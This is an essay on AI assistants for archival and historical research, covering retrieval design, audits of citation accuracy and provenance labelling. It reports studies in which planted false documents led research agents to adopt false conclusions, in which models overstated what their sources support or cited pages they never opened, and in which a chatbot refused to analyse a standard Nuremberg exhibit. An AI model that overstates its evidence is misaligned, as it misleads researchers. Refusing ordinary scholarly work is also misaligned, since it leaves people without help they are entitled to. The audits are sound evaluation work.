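In *A Large Language Model Walks Into an Archive*, Cameron Blevins, a historian of the American West, describes a smaller mistake that did more damage. He had spent days at the Huntington Library in California transcribing letters between four orphaned siblings, the Curtises. On 8 September 1886, Benjamin Curtis wrote from Arizona Territory to tell his sister Delia that he had a daughter. About two years after ChatGPT came out, Blevins gave photographs of the letter to a version of it made for transcribing handwriting. Within seconds it produced a transcription with hardly any errors,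 and then a good short summary.

But ChatGPT had read the baby's name as "Selia Etta". Benjamin had written "Delia Etta", after his sisters Delia and Henrietta, whom he called Etta. The siblings had lost their parents as small children, and the name was a way of holding the family together. Blevins regards it as an important part of the letter. The summary mentioned the importance of family bonds, which could be said of almost any birth announcement, but missed that the baby was named after Benjamin's sisters.

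A current model might well read the D correctly, especially with another Delia in the same letter. But even a perfect transcription wouldn't identify Etta, and a reader needs to know who she was to fully understand the letter. Benjamin didn't explain the name, because his sister would understand it at once, and Blevins understood it because he had read dozens of the family's other letters.

The next step is to cut documents into passages. Archibot's developers use overlapping chunks of about 300 tokens (a couple of hundred words), so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk may be whole in the next. They store each chunk with metadata such as the document's type, reference number, title and year. A reader can use the reference number to find the original. But unless the developers also store the folder heading and the neighbouring documents, the model has to interpret the passage without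 them.

Search also becomes less reliable. The letter about Dr Weber does not contain the words "war crimes", so its vector would probably be far from that of a question about war criminals, and the search would miss it. Developers could add the folder's heading to the text of every chunk before indexing it. Oard did something similar for whole boxes when he translated the State Department's codes into ordinary words and indexed those.

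Ranking then replaces the archive's order with one based on the user's question. Archibot merges the 10 best results of a keyword search with the 20 best of a vector search and scores them again. It keeps at most eight, and only those that score more than 0.4 times the highest score. The best result is always kept, even when it is a poor match, because the threshold is set relative to its score. The model may receive eight passages from eight different files and decades.

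Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, tested how ranking affects historical searches, using 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*. When they searched with the vocabulary of the 1970s, the ranking returned no passages from the 1950s. A historian who relied on that search could conclude that nobody in the 1950s had discussed the subject, when the collection included articles that discussed it in other words.

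They also compared the similarity scores with a language model's ratings of how relevant each passage was. The rank correlation was only 0.275, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This shows that two automatic methods disagree, but not that historians would agree with the model's ratings. Keyword and vector searches also found largely different articles, which supports Archibot's use of both. *TRACE* (2026) reviews research which found that keyword methods handle historical vocabulary better than embeddings do, and that filtering by date can make results much more precise.

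An index can also help researchers find records in places they wouldn't think to look. Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues point out in *Archives and AI* (2021) that provenance and original order are only one way to organise records, and that indexing by content gives archives other, more fluid orders. A historian of childhood probably wouldn't look in secret political reports from the Netherlands Indies, but a content index could find the passage about Stoler's nursemaids there in seconds. The historian would then need the original order to see why the passage matters, so the assistant should show the file as well as the passage.

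### The lure of "instant history"

Finn and Khosrowi are more concerned with what archives lead users to expect. They discuss NARA's planned "Archie AI", Archibot and the Luxembourg National Library's chatbot. They think such tools could be very useful for finding documents, for example by bringing together papers that share a theme but no keyword, but they object to how providers present them. They borrow the philosophical idea of conceptual disruption, in which a technology unsettles how people normally use a concept, and apply it to "source", "archive", "historian" and "history".

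They argue, first, that providers blur search with interpretation. Archibot's page invited users to type a search and then to enter a question. One suggested question was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", and a demonstration at NARA used the question of how the Kennedy assassination had affected the Cold War. A finding aid can lead a reader to papers on either subject, but someone still has to interpret them.

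Providers also write as if archives could talk. The Parliament called its tool "Ask the EP Archives" and announced that its historical archives "now speak directly to citizens". In NARA's training materials, the chatbot introduced itself as an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some staff. This language leaves out the people who wrote, selected and digitised the documents, and the software that interprets them.

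Finn and Khosrowi fear that users will forget this mediation, mistake the digital holdings for a complete view of the past, imagine archives as tidy, and think history is simpler than it is. Historians search widely, choose sources by criteria they can state, criticise them, put them in context and compare their findings with other people's research. An assistant that goes straight from a few documents to a report skips much of this. They note that at the European Parliament, an answer drew on at most 10 documents from a subset of 75,000 quality-checked files, out of 1.5 million available. The subset is 5% of the total, and a fluent paragraph would not alert a reader to that.

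Finn and Khosrowi accept that some of the problems are familiar but argue that assistants make them worse. They are responding to the objection that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots, that poor history is nothing new, and that the public never had a firm concept of "archive" for a machine to disrupt. In the past, a layperson could ignore the historian's expertise fairly safely. Now the same person may rely on a system that is more opaque and more error-prone than the expert it seems to replace. Historians, however, do have settled concepts of source and evidence, and they have to decide how a chatbot's output fits them.

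The part of this reply about errors is becoming outdated, because Finn and Khosrowi cite a 2023 catalogue of ChatGPT's failures and models have improved greatly since then. But the problem of coverage doesn't depend on the model's skill. A better model would write a better paragraph from ten documents, but it would still be working from only those ten unless the designers let it search again, as a deep research agent does.

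Their proposals are mostly about wording. Providers should explain what the tool is for, how many documents it searches and how many it uses for an answer. They should warn about invented statements, wrong references and less familiar problems, such as safety filters that suppress a source or translations that introduce modern assumptions. This information should appear in the interface, instructions and publicity, with technical documentation in plain and advanced versions.

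They would drop slogans like "Ask the Archives" and call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer". They also suggest rethinking the question-and-answer format, which gives an illusion of completeness that a list of sources doesn't. Researchers should be able to download their chats, as a Portuguese colonial archive project already allows, and should disclose how they used the assistant.

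They also want research on how much answers vary, because the same question can produce different replies. The Parliament has partly dealt with this by setting Archibot's temperature to 0, which reduces randomness in its choice of words. Two users who phrase the same question differently may still get different documents.

HistoRAG, by Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, has a different interface that splits the work into two phases, following the old German distinction between *Heuristik*, the gathering of sources, and interpretation. In the first phase, the historian describes a topic, such as West German press coverage of automation between 1950 and 1970, and the software fills a quota of articles for each period. A model then rates the articles by the historian's criteria and gives reasons, which the historian can dispute. Only articles the historian transfers go on to the second phase, where the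 historian asks a question about them, such as how opinions of computers changed. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann call the resulting texts *Zwischentexte*, "intermediate texts", and want historians to treat them as proposals, not findings. This takes longer than typing a question, and a casual visitor might not bother, but it gives historians control over the step that Archibot automates.

### The assistants in 2026

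The Parliament has not taken the advice on wording. In August 2026 the Archives of the European Parliament still invited users on its home page to "chat directly with the Archive's documents". Delépine says Archibot now uses a maximum of eight documents, which is lower than the limit Finn and Khosrowi reported. The Luxembourg library launched its chatbot in October 2023 as a free experimental tool and still labels it experimental. On the chatbot's help page, the library tells users that each answer draws on a predefined number of articles, which is closer to what Finn and Khosrowi want.

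NARA has moved more slowly than it planned. 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’* reported in 2024 that the agency would launch Archie AI for the public that December, and that some employees were worried. NARA's inventory of AI projects, updated in February 2026, lists a search tool for its catalogue, now spelled "ArchiAI", as a pilot in progress. It separately lists a chat interface for archival documents as "planned for future pilot".

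Newer services put more emphasis on finding documents. The National Diet Library's Current Awareness Portal (2026) reports that ADEAC, a Japanese platform for digital archives, began a trial of natural-language searching, called "AI search support", on 24 August 2026. Riksarkivet has opened finding aids covering 80,000 archives to outside assistants. An assistant with that access can look up how archivists described a collection as well as what its pages contain, though it may not pass this on to the user.

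### Evidence from users, and the case for access

Finn and Khosrowi inferred what people might come to believe from interfaces, announcements and public comments, without studying users. One of their best pieces of evidence is a LinkedIn comment that welcomed Archibot because it made history available in a way that was "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated". The commenter had plainly misunderstood archives, but may already have done so before Archibot existed, and people who comment on a product launch are not a representative sample of its users. The "Expert Archivist" and the Kennedy question came from internal NARA materials, so the public never saw them in a working service.

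Their argument is therefore a good reason to test users' beliefs, but it is weaker as evidence of harm. An experiment could give two groups the same assistant, called "Ask the Archives" for one and "document synthesis" for the other, and then ask each group how much of the collection they thought it had read. EIPA's *Unlocking European Parliament cultural heritage archives* reports that the Parliament's project counts searches, but that count won't settle the matter because it goes up whether people read the documents or only the summary. Riksarkivet may learn more from its survey, which runs until the end of 2026, and from the interviews and workshop it plans.

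A fair test must also compare the assistant with what users would do without it. Many would not visit an archive at all. Oard writes that staff at NARA take several hours to deliver a box, and a reader can need hours more to go through it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has over 36 million index cards on prisoners of war and civilian internees from the Second World War. While it digitises the cards, it accepts requests for information about these people only once a year. It expects to open an online platform by the end of 2027. For a family trying to find out what happened to a grandfather, an imperfect search would be far more useful than a well-ordered archive in Geneva.

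Language is another barrier. Archibot takes questions in all 24 official languages of the European Union and can summarise documents that nobody has translated. Delépine gives the example of a question in Maltese about a debate in 1965. He goes too far when he promises accurate answers, but a Maltese speaker who reads no French or German could previously have done little with the original. This reader gains more from the assistant than a historian in Brussels does, but is less able to check its answers. A link to the French page would not be enough, so the assistant would have to show a translation beside the original passage.

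## How often do AI citations support the claims attached to them?

A link to the original page helps readers only if the page supports the sentence beside it. Suppose an assistant writes that the German occupiers cut Luxembourg's bread ration in January 1944. The sourcing for that claim can fail in five ways.

1. The assistant cites an article, catalogue number or web address that never existed.
2. The article was once online, but the link is now dead.
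3. The link opens a real article about rationing that doesn't mention a cut.
4. The sentence has no citation.
5. The cited article does report the cut, but the assistant has left out another one reporting that the occupiers restored the ration a week later.

Readers can discover a dead link by clicking it, and those who open the article on rationing will see that it doesn't mention a cut. But nothing in the answer shows what it omits, so only someone who has read more widely will notice the omission.

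### Citation recall and precision

Auditors mostly use two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement next to them.

Suppose an answer has 10 factual statements and 12 citations. Nine of the citations fully support the six statements they are attached to. The other three are attached to two statements that the cited articles don't support, and the last two statements have no citation. Citation recall is 60% (6 of 10 statements are fully supported), and citation precision is 75% (9 of 12 citations support their statements).

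An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it made ten statements and gave only one a citation, which supported it, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. Both can be perfect even when the answer is wrong, because the cited source is wrong or the assistant ignored contrary evidence.

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that they often cite inaccurately. Later auditors still cite this finding, but the models have changed several times since 2023, so the paper is now mainly a historical baseline.

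### Invented sources and dead links

Models invent far fewer references when they have access to real ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models had to supply references without searching the web, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained an invented one, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, but it answered only about half the time.

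In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose their references from a list of records. Each model cited something outside the list at most 1.2% of the time, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.09%. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

Assistants that search the web fall somewhere between these two cases. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their software requested each address and, if it got an error, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead link with a saved copy as stale and one without a copy as invented.

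Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% looked invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent, which cited an average of 113 links per question, had the highest rate of both. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% looked invented, so most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's simpler search models looked invented, although each model supplied only 300 to 400 links.

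Calling any one link "invented" is a guess, because the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page. A small archive's catalogue entry could be online for years without anyone saving it, and would count as invented once a redesign of the archive's website broke the link. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they left out sites that block automated visitors, but pages missing from the Wayback Machine inflate the estimates. Their totals are also inconsistent, because they report 53,090 links for the ten systems, while the counts for each system add up to 23,269.

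In a second test, with 168,021 links from three newer models, the share of dead links varied by academic field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The spread was wider for individual models. For example, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

Rao and colleagues also wrote a short program that checks links and let models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked visits. Still, a developer with a reasonably good model can now remove nearly all the dead links the program can detect, at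 little cost.

### What invented references cost archives

A paper letter in an archive may have no web address, so checking links can't verify a reference to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns researchers about such references in its *Important notice*. Chatbots have produced catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms that never existed. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

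When nobody can find a document, the ICRC has to reassure people that it isn't withholding it. The reference may be incomplete, or the document may be in another institution, so archivists have to search before they can dismiss a strange reference.

The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions contain invented citations, so 15% is not the rate at which ChatGPT invents them. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder for staff "to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to prove that a published work doesn't. A published book should appear in other libraries' catalogues, but a single letter may be in a box that nobody has catalogued.

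The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose when a reference came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification. That is understandable, though some people with genuine but badly written references will get less help as a result.

The ICRC overstates the problem when it tells readers that generative AI always produces an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. DeepSeek indicated that no information existed when Sand asked about the schoolgirl's diary, and Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to supply a biomedical reference. But many models rarely abstain, and only two of the 26 in the biomedical test declined to answer at all.

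### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then paired each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. An AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

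More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the 14 models, and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic for all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The share of claims that the cited pages supported was much lower, ranging from 24.4% for the open model OSS-120B to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the starkest case, GPT-5.4, nearly all the links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 47.7% of the claims. A reader who clicked a few of its citations and skimmed the pages would probably be reassured.

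Onweller and colleagues then varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the fall came between 2 and 10 calls, so the problem isn't confined to very high limits. The researchers suspect information overload, which is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more ambitious claims. The tables for this test also give percentages without the number of citations.

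*DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared nine search engines and deep research agents as they were publicly available in August 2025. The researchers put 303 questions to the systems through their ordinary websites. They broke each answer into statements and made two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid showed which sources the answer cited for each statement, and the other showed which sources supported that statement.

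Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy, which is the same as precision, and citation thoroughness, which is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, and the sources could have supplied ten correct ones, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support from any listed source. Most of the other systems were far less accurate, including GPT-4.5's search, at 39.8%. You.com's deep research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average but left two thirds of them uncited, which makes an answer look better researched than it is.

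Some of these figures appear inconsistent. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. They also report that 97.5% of the relevant statements by Perplexity's deep research mode had no support, although 58.0% of its citations were accurate. The last two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few answers contained nearly all the citations.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where citations go wrong in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, one agent searches, another writes notes and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

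The researchers traced each faulty sentence back through the system and sorted the errors into four types: an agent invented the claim, relied on notes that had no citation, dropped the citation it was given, or kept only some of the citations it needed. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and most of these were problems with citations rather than invented claims. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers could not open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached invented statistics to real sources.

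When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of another agent's notes, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1% on a larger set of 50 questions. The reports' overall quality score hardly changed. Similarly, TrajectoryKit scored about as well as MS-Agent for quality despite its very low recall. Rankings of report quality are therefore a poor guide to whether citations support the claims attached to them.

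### How far to trust these percentages

All of these auditors used AI judges to decide whether a source supports a claim, because people couldn't read tens of thousands of pages. The judges are decent but not very precise. On 100 test cases, the correlation between DeepTRACE's judge and human annotators was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hirsch and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 judgments by hand to calibrate their judge but did not report an agreement rate.

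The measured rate of citation errors can depend as much on the choice of judge as on the choice of assistant. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) includes an audit of 4,649 real citations that three models gave when answering biomedical questions. One AI judge decided that 15.9% of them were to the wrong paper, and another put the figure at 10.6%.

A judge's scores also depend on how much of each page it reads. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, the judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. They state no limit for the judge of factual support. If the same limit applied, that judge would have missed everything further down a long page, and the cutoff would explain some of the low scores. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used the full text but excluded the pages they couldn't retrieve, about 15% of the total.

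*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search after which an AI assistant reported that exactly 20 documents dated from 1920. The search had found 4,772 but listed only the first 20. Three AI verifiers rejected the answer when the search results included a notice that 4,752 more documents matched. Without that notice, a verifier that sees only the list cannot detect the error.

The audits also define success differently, which matters a lot for the two uncited statements in the ten-statement answer above. Onweller and colleagues' software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so the two statements could be assigned a citation meant for another statement and fail because it doesn't support them. Under DeepTRACE's measure of unsupported statements, the same two would pass if any listed source supported them. Hirsch and colleagues would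 count them as failures of recall.

Citation precision also depends on how partial support is counted. A sentence may give a birth year from one article and a death year from another. Onweller and colleagues test each citation separately, so both could fail even though together they support all of it. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if the passage supports "some key points" of the statement. In OpenBioRQ, 37.4% of citations fully supported their claim and another 46.7% partly supported it, so precision is 37% if an auditor counts only full support and 84% if partial support also counts.

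For these reasons, percentages from different audits are not directly comparable. Comparisons within an audit are safer because the same judge applied the same rules to every system. Several teams also independently found a gap between working links and supported claims that is too wide for judging errors alone to explain easily.

### Newer models and overstated claims

Many of the product-level figures are already out of date. Rao and colleagues' ten systems included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepTRACE describes websites as they were in August 2025, and the newest models in Onweller and colleagues' audit were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These studies' rankings are therefore not a reliable guide for choosing an assistant today.

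In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, for a fault they call smoothing, which is subtler than a missing or wrong citation. A report smooths a claim when it draws a conclusion that its sources partly support but leaves out the conditions and contrary findings in those same sources.

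For example, one report on ways to train AI across several institutions without pooling their data claimed that one method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data. According to the cited documents, the method reduces the problem, but results still get worse as the differences grow. Such a claim might well pass an ordinary test of support, because some of the cited evidence does back it.

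To find these cases, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge compared the two sets of evidence and scored the conclusion for smoothing, from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing.

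GPT Sol 5.6 did best, with 25% to 27% of its conclusions scoring 3 or above, depending on the set of questions. The range was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini's deep research agent. These figures are probably too high, because a person who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed that smoothing was material in only 62% of the cases the judge had flagged. Two people scoring the same conclusions gave identical scores 58% of the time, so the scoring is partly subjective.

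One cause is that the models didn't open most of the documents they cited. GPT Luna 5.6, a sibling of Sol, opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. A historian's footnote implies that the author consulted the document, but readers can't assume that a model has read the page it cites, even though the page may still support the claim.

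When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone lowered the share nearly as much.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included a still newer model, GPT-6. An AI evaluator scored the evidence in GPT-6's deep research reports 86 out of 100, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These scores rate the quality of the evidence, not the percentage of supported claims. The evaluator agreed with people about which of two reports had better evidence only 58.75% of the time, its worst result on any of the five criteria. The best systems have probably improved since 2025, but large differences between products remain.

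An assistant can also leave out evidence because of how the user phrased the question. DeepTRACE asked 168 debate questions that each lean to one side, and counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in its "Think Deeper" mode to 94.8%. When asked "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?", GPT-5 argued for the side each question favored, and every citation in both answers could still be accurate.

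### When the source itself is wrong

An accurate citation to a false document also passes these tests. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such documents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a conclusion, checked that it was false, and had a model write documents arguing for it. The documents were written as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts and attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority. The researchers added them to the material available to two open-source agents, each running on three different models.

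No report reached the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% of reports adopted that conclusion as their own with a single document. Neither adding more documents nor the document's position in the search results made much difference.

Appearance mattered more. When documents supposedly came from prestigious institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 46.2% for obscure ones. The rate was also 61.0% for documents presented as scientific papers, but 37.5% for those presented as social media posts. Official-looking logos similarly misled many of the historians and students in Wineburg and McGrew's experiment.

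Timing mattered even more. When the document arrived at the start, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that receives the document early may later find something that contradicts it, or may lose track of it.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. Their usual document imitated a paper from a prestigious institution, the most persuasive combination of format and source, and they planted it where the agent's searches could find it. An agent might be much less likely to find such a document on the open web. They also tested Gemini's deep research agent, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. But they had to supply these documents as local files, and an assistant has some reason to rely on files from a user. Gemini's rate was also much lower,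 at 8%, when the institution was obscure.

Five AI models had checked every document beforehand and unanimously judged each one misleading. But an agent in the middle of a long research task doesn't necessarily make that check. Asking for verification in the prompt, or having a second agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't solve it. For one of the three models, using both methods together worked slightly worse than using either alone.

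An agent that treats a document as sound because it looks like a paper has skipped external criticism, the part of source criticism that checks where a document came from and whether it is authentic. A precise citation to that document only makes the mistake easier to trace.

### One historian's sessions

Automated audits cover thousands of citations but mostly test web research. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington describes her own work with seven chatbots over two and a half years. Waddington, who teaches the history of genocide and political violence at the University of Leeds, sorts the failures she has documented into four types.

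1. Structural absence is a gap that the answer doesn't disclose. In June 2025 she asked four leading models about good forest management, and all four left out Indigenous methods, which environmental scholars have written about extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026.
2. Governed suppression is a refusal that looks like an inability. One chatbot replied that it didn't have the capacity to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, an exhibit from the Nuremberg trials that undergraduates have studied for decades.
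3. Representational distortion turns real material into something wrong. A chatbot described the figures on an antisemitic German election poster as idealised "Aryans", when they were caricatures of Jewish politicians.
4. Epistemic instability covers accounts that shift or have no basis. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and built an interpretation on the mistake.

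The typology is useful because citation recall and precision would miss many of the failures it describes. A refusal contains no claims to check, and an answer about forests can have excellent citations for everything it includes. The typology is weak evidence of how common these failures are, because Waddington reports selected sessions, on subjects where chatbots are especially cautious, and doesn't count the sessions that went well. She argues that the failures are not bugs that a patch will fix, because they recur across companies and countries. That doesn't quite follow, since companies can change their rules on refusals, and a better model might well recognise *Mein Kampf*.

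She is open to the technology and has used it to build archival databases in days instead of months and to find Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about.

In one example, she asked ChatGPT for the publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. Later in the same session, it pointed her to a mention of the book in Goebbels' diary, and she found the entry when she checked. In another session, it denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book.

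In a third session it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The link worked and led to an edition of the right book, so an automated check for working links and relevant content would very likely have passed it. Waddington opened the file and found a neo-Nazi edition whose preface honoured the publisher as a martyr.

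## How can an assistant separate what it read from what it inferred or remembered?

Waddington discovered the neo-Nazi edition by opening the file. Few readers will open the file for every citation, so they need another way to tell which sentences in an answer come from a document. Historians working on a Cuban prison archive have built this distinction into their database.

### The Havana prison registers

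In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026), a historian of slavery, describes how his team is using an AI model to transcribe the nineteenth-century registers of Havana's royal prison. The twelve volumes run to tens of thousands of pages and list thousands of prisoners by name, age, legal condition, alleged offence and arresting authority, along with what became of them. Sanjurjo studies people like Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower whom the authorities sentenced in 1836 to two hundred lashes and ten years in Melilla. The state's own ledgers are the main surviving record of such lives, so if the transcription misses a line, historians may have no other source for it.

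The model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. When it makes a mistake, it usually leaves something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the brief line recording a prisoner's death. Someone who checks each transcribed detail against the page will spot an invented one but may not notice that another is missing.

The team assumes that errors will happen and has four safeguards against them.

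1. They get two blind readings of each page, so that neither reading can influence the other. If only one of them includes a death, somebody needs to look at the page.
2. They record confidence for each field instead of giving the whole entry one score. A name may be perfectly clear while the age beside it is a blot.
3. They keep what was on the page and what they reconstructed from context in separate fields, and attach the evidence for each reconstruction.
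4. They document corrections in sequence and never silently overwrite an earlier reading. A later historian can see what changed and reverse a bad correction.

Two blind readings catch omissions only if their mistakes differ, and two runs of the same model could both skip the margin. The team therefore leaves any judgment that changes the meaning of a record to people, above all to the colleagues in Havana who know the books best. Sanjurjo admits that the models' biases on colonial Spanish records are still largely unmeasured, and gives no error rates for the workflow. The project is good evidence that a small team can work this way on a large archive, but it doesn't show how many omissions the safeguards catch.

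### Five labels

Sanjurjo wants students to mark each claim in an essay as read, inferred or unknown. For an assistant, "read" should be split into quoted and paraphrased, because a reader can check a quotation much faster than a paraphrase. An assistant also needs a label for what the model learned in training. Five labels would then cover most sentences: quoted, paraphrased, inferred, remembered from training, and unknown.

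1. "Quoted" means that the words appear exactly in the cited passage.
2. "Paraphrased" means that one passage supports every detail of the sentence in other words.
3. "Inferred" means that no passage states the claim, but several passages together make it likely or certain. The assistant should list the passages and any assumption that connects them.
4. "From training" means that the model made the claim and the assistant has no passage to support it. The claim may be common knowledge or an invention, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.
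5. "Not found" means that the assistant looked for something in the sources and didn't find it. The label should specify which sources it searched.

"Inferred" also applies to a conclusion drawn from a single passage, such as a birth year worked out from a prisoner's age. All five labels describe only the evidence for a sentence, so a sentence that quotes a clerk's lie is still labeled "quoted".

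### Three ways to connect a sentence to a source

The most common method is to cite while writing. The assistant gives the model numbered passages and tells it to put the number of the supporting passage after each sentence. The model predicts that number the same way it predicts words, so the number isn't guaranteed to be right.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version of this method. Their software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quotation. During a quotation, it allows only words that continue the document's text. This guarantees that the quotation is exact, but the model can still quote a sentence unrelated to the claim.

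The second method is to add citations after the model has written its answer, using a separate step that looks for a passage to match each sentence. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this with citing while writing on four datasets, mostly using one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Two university library staff judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those cited during writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the sources. The gap between 94% and 27% is odd, because the correctness score already includes the share of correct sources that a method finds.

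Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes work. That is reasonable if the aim is to give readers something to check for as many sentences as possible. But the assistant will often find a passage that agrees with a sentence even if it wrote that sentence from training, and it would then wrongly present the sentence as something it had read.

A mixed approach is to let the model write an approximate quotation, then use software to replace it with the closest real passage. When Yeginbergen and colleagues did this with the model Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, the score for citing the right passage rose from 12.8 to 61.9 out of 100. With another small model on biomedical questions, the score fell from 28.8 to 20.9. In most of their tests, the models found the right document much more often than the right passage within it.

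The third method is to choose quotations first and write only from them.

1. The model copies out every passage that addresses the question.
2. Software confirms that each passage really is in the document and discards any that isn't.
3. The model receives the question and the surviving quotations, without the full documents, and writes the answer.
4. Each sentence keeps a link to the quotations behind it.

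*ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research papers, relies on the first of these steps. Its prompt forbids the model to paraphrase and tells it to return an empty list for any document that contains nothing relevant. Users get no summary, but they don't have to check any sentences written by the model. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), the model instead writes a small program that builds the answer from source sentences, and the program's steps show which ones went into each sentence of the answer. The method also works on a finished text, but then the program only reconstructs how somebody could have written it.

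Choosing quotations first makes answers easiest to check, but the model then writes from extracts, which breaks Langlois and Seignobos's rule that historians should not use a phrase without reading the whole text. The model can still add facts from training while writing, so the assistant has to check the answer whichever method it uses.

### Checking each claim

A check should run before the user sees the answer.

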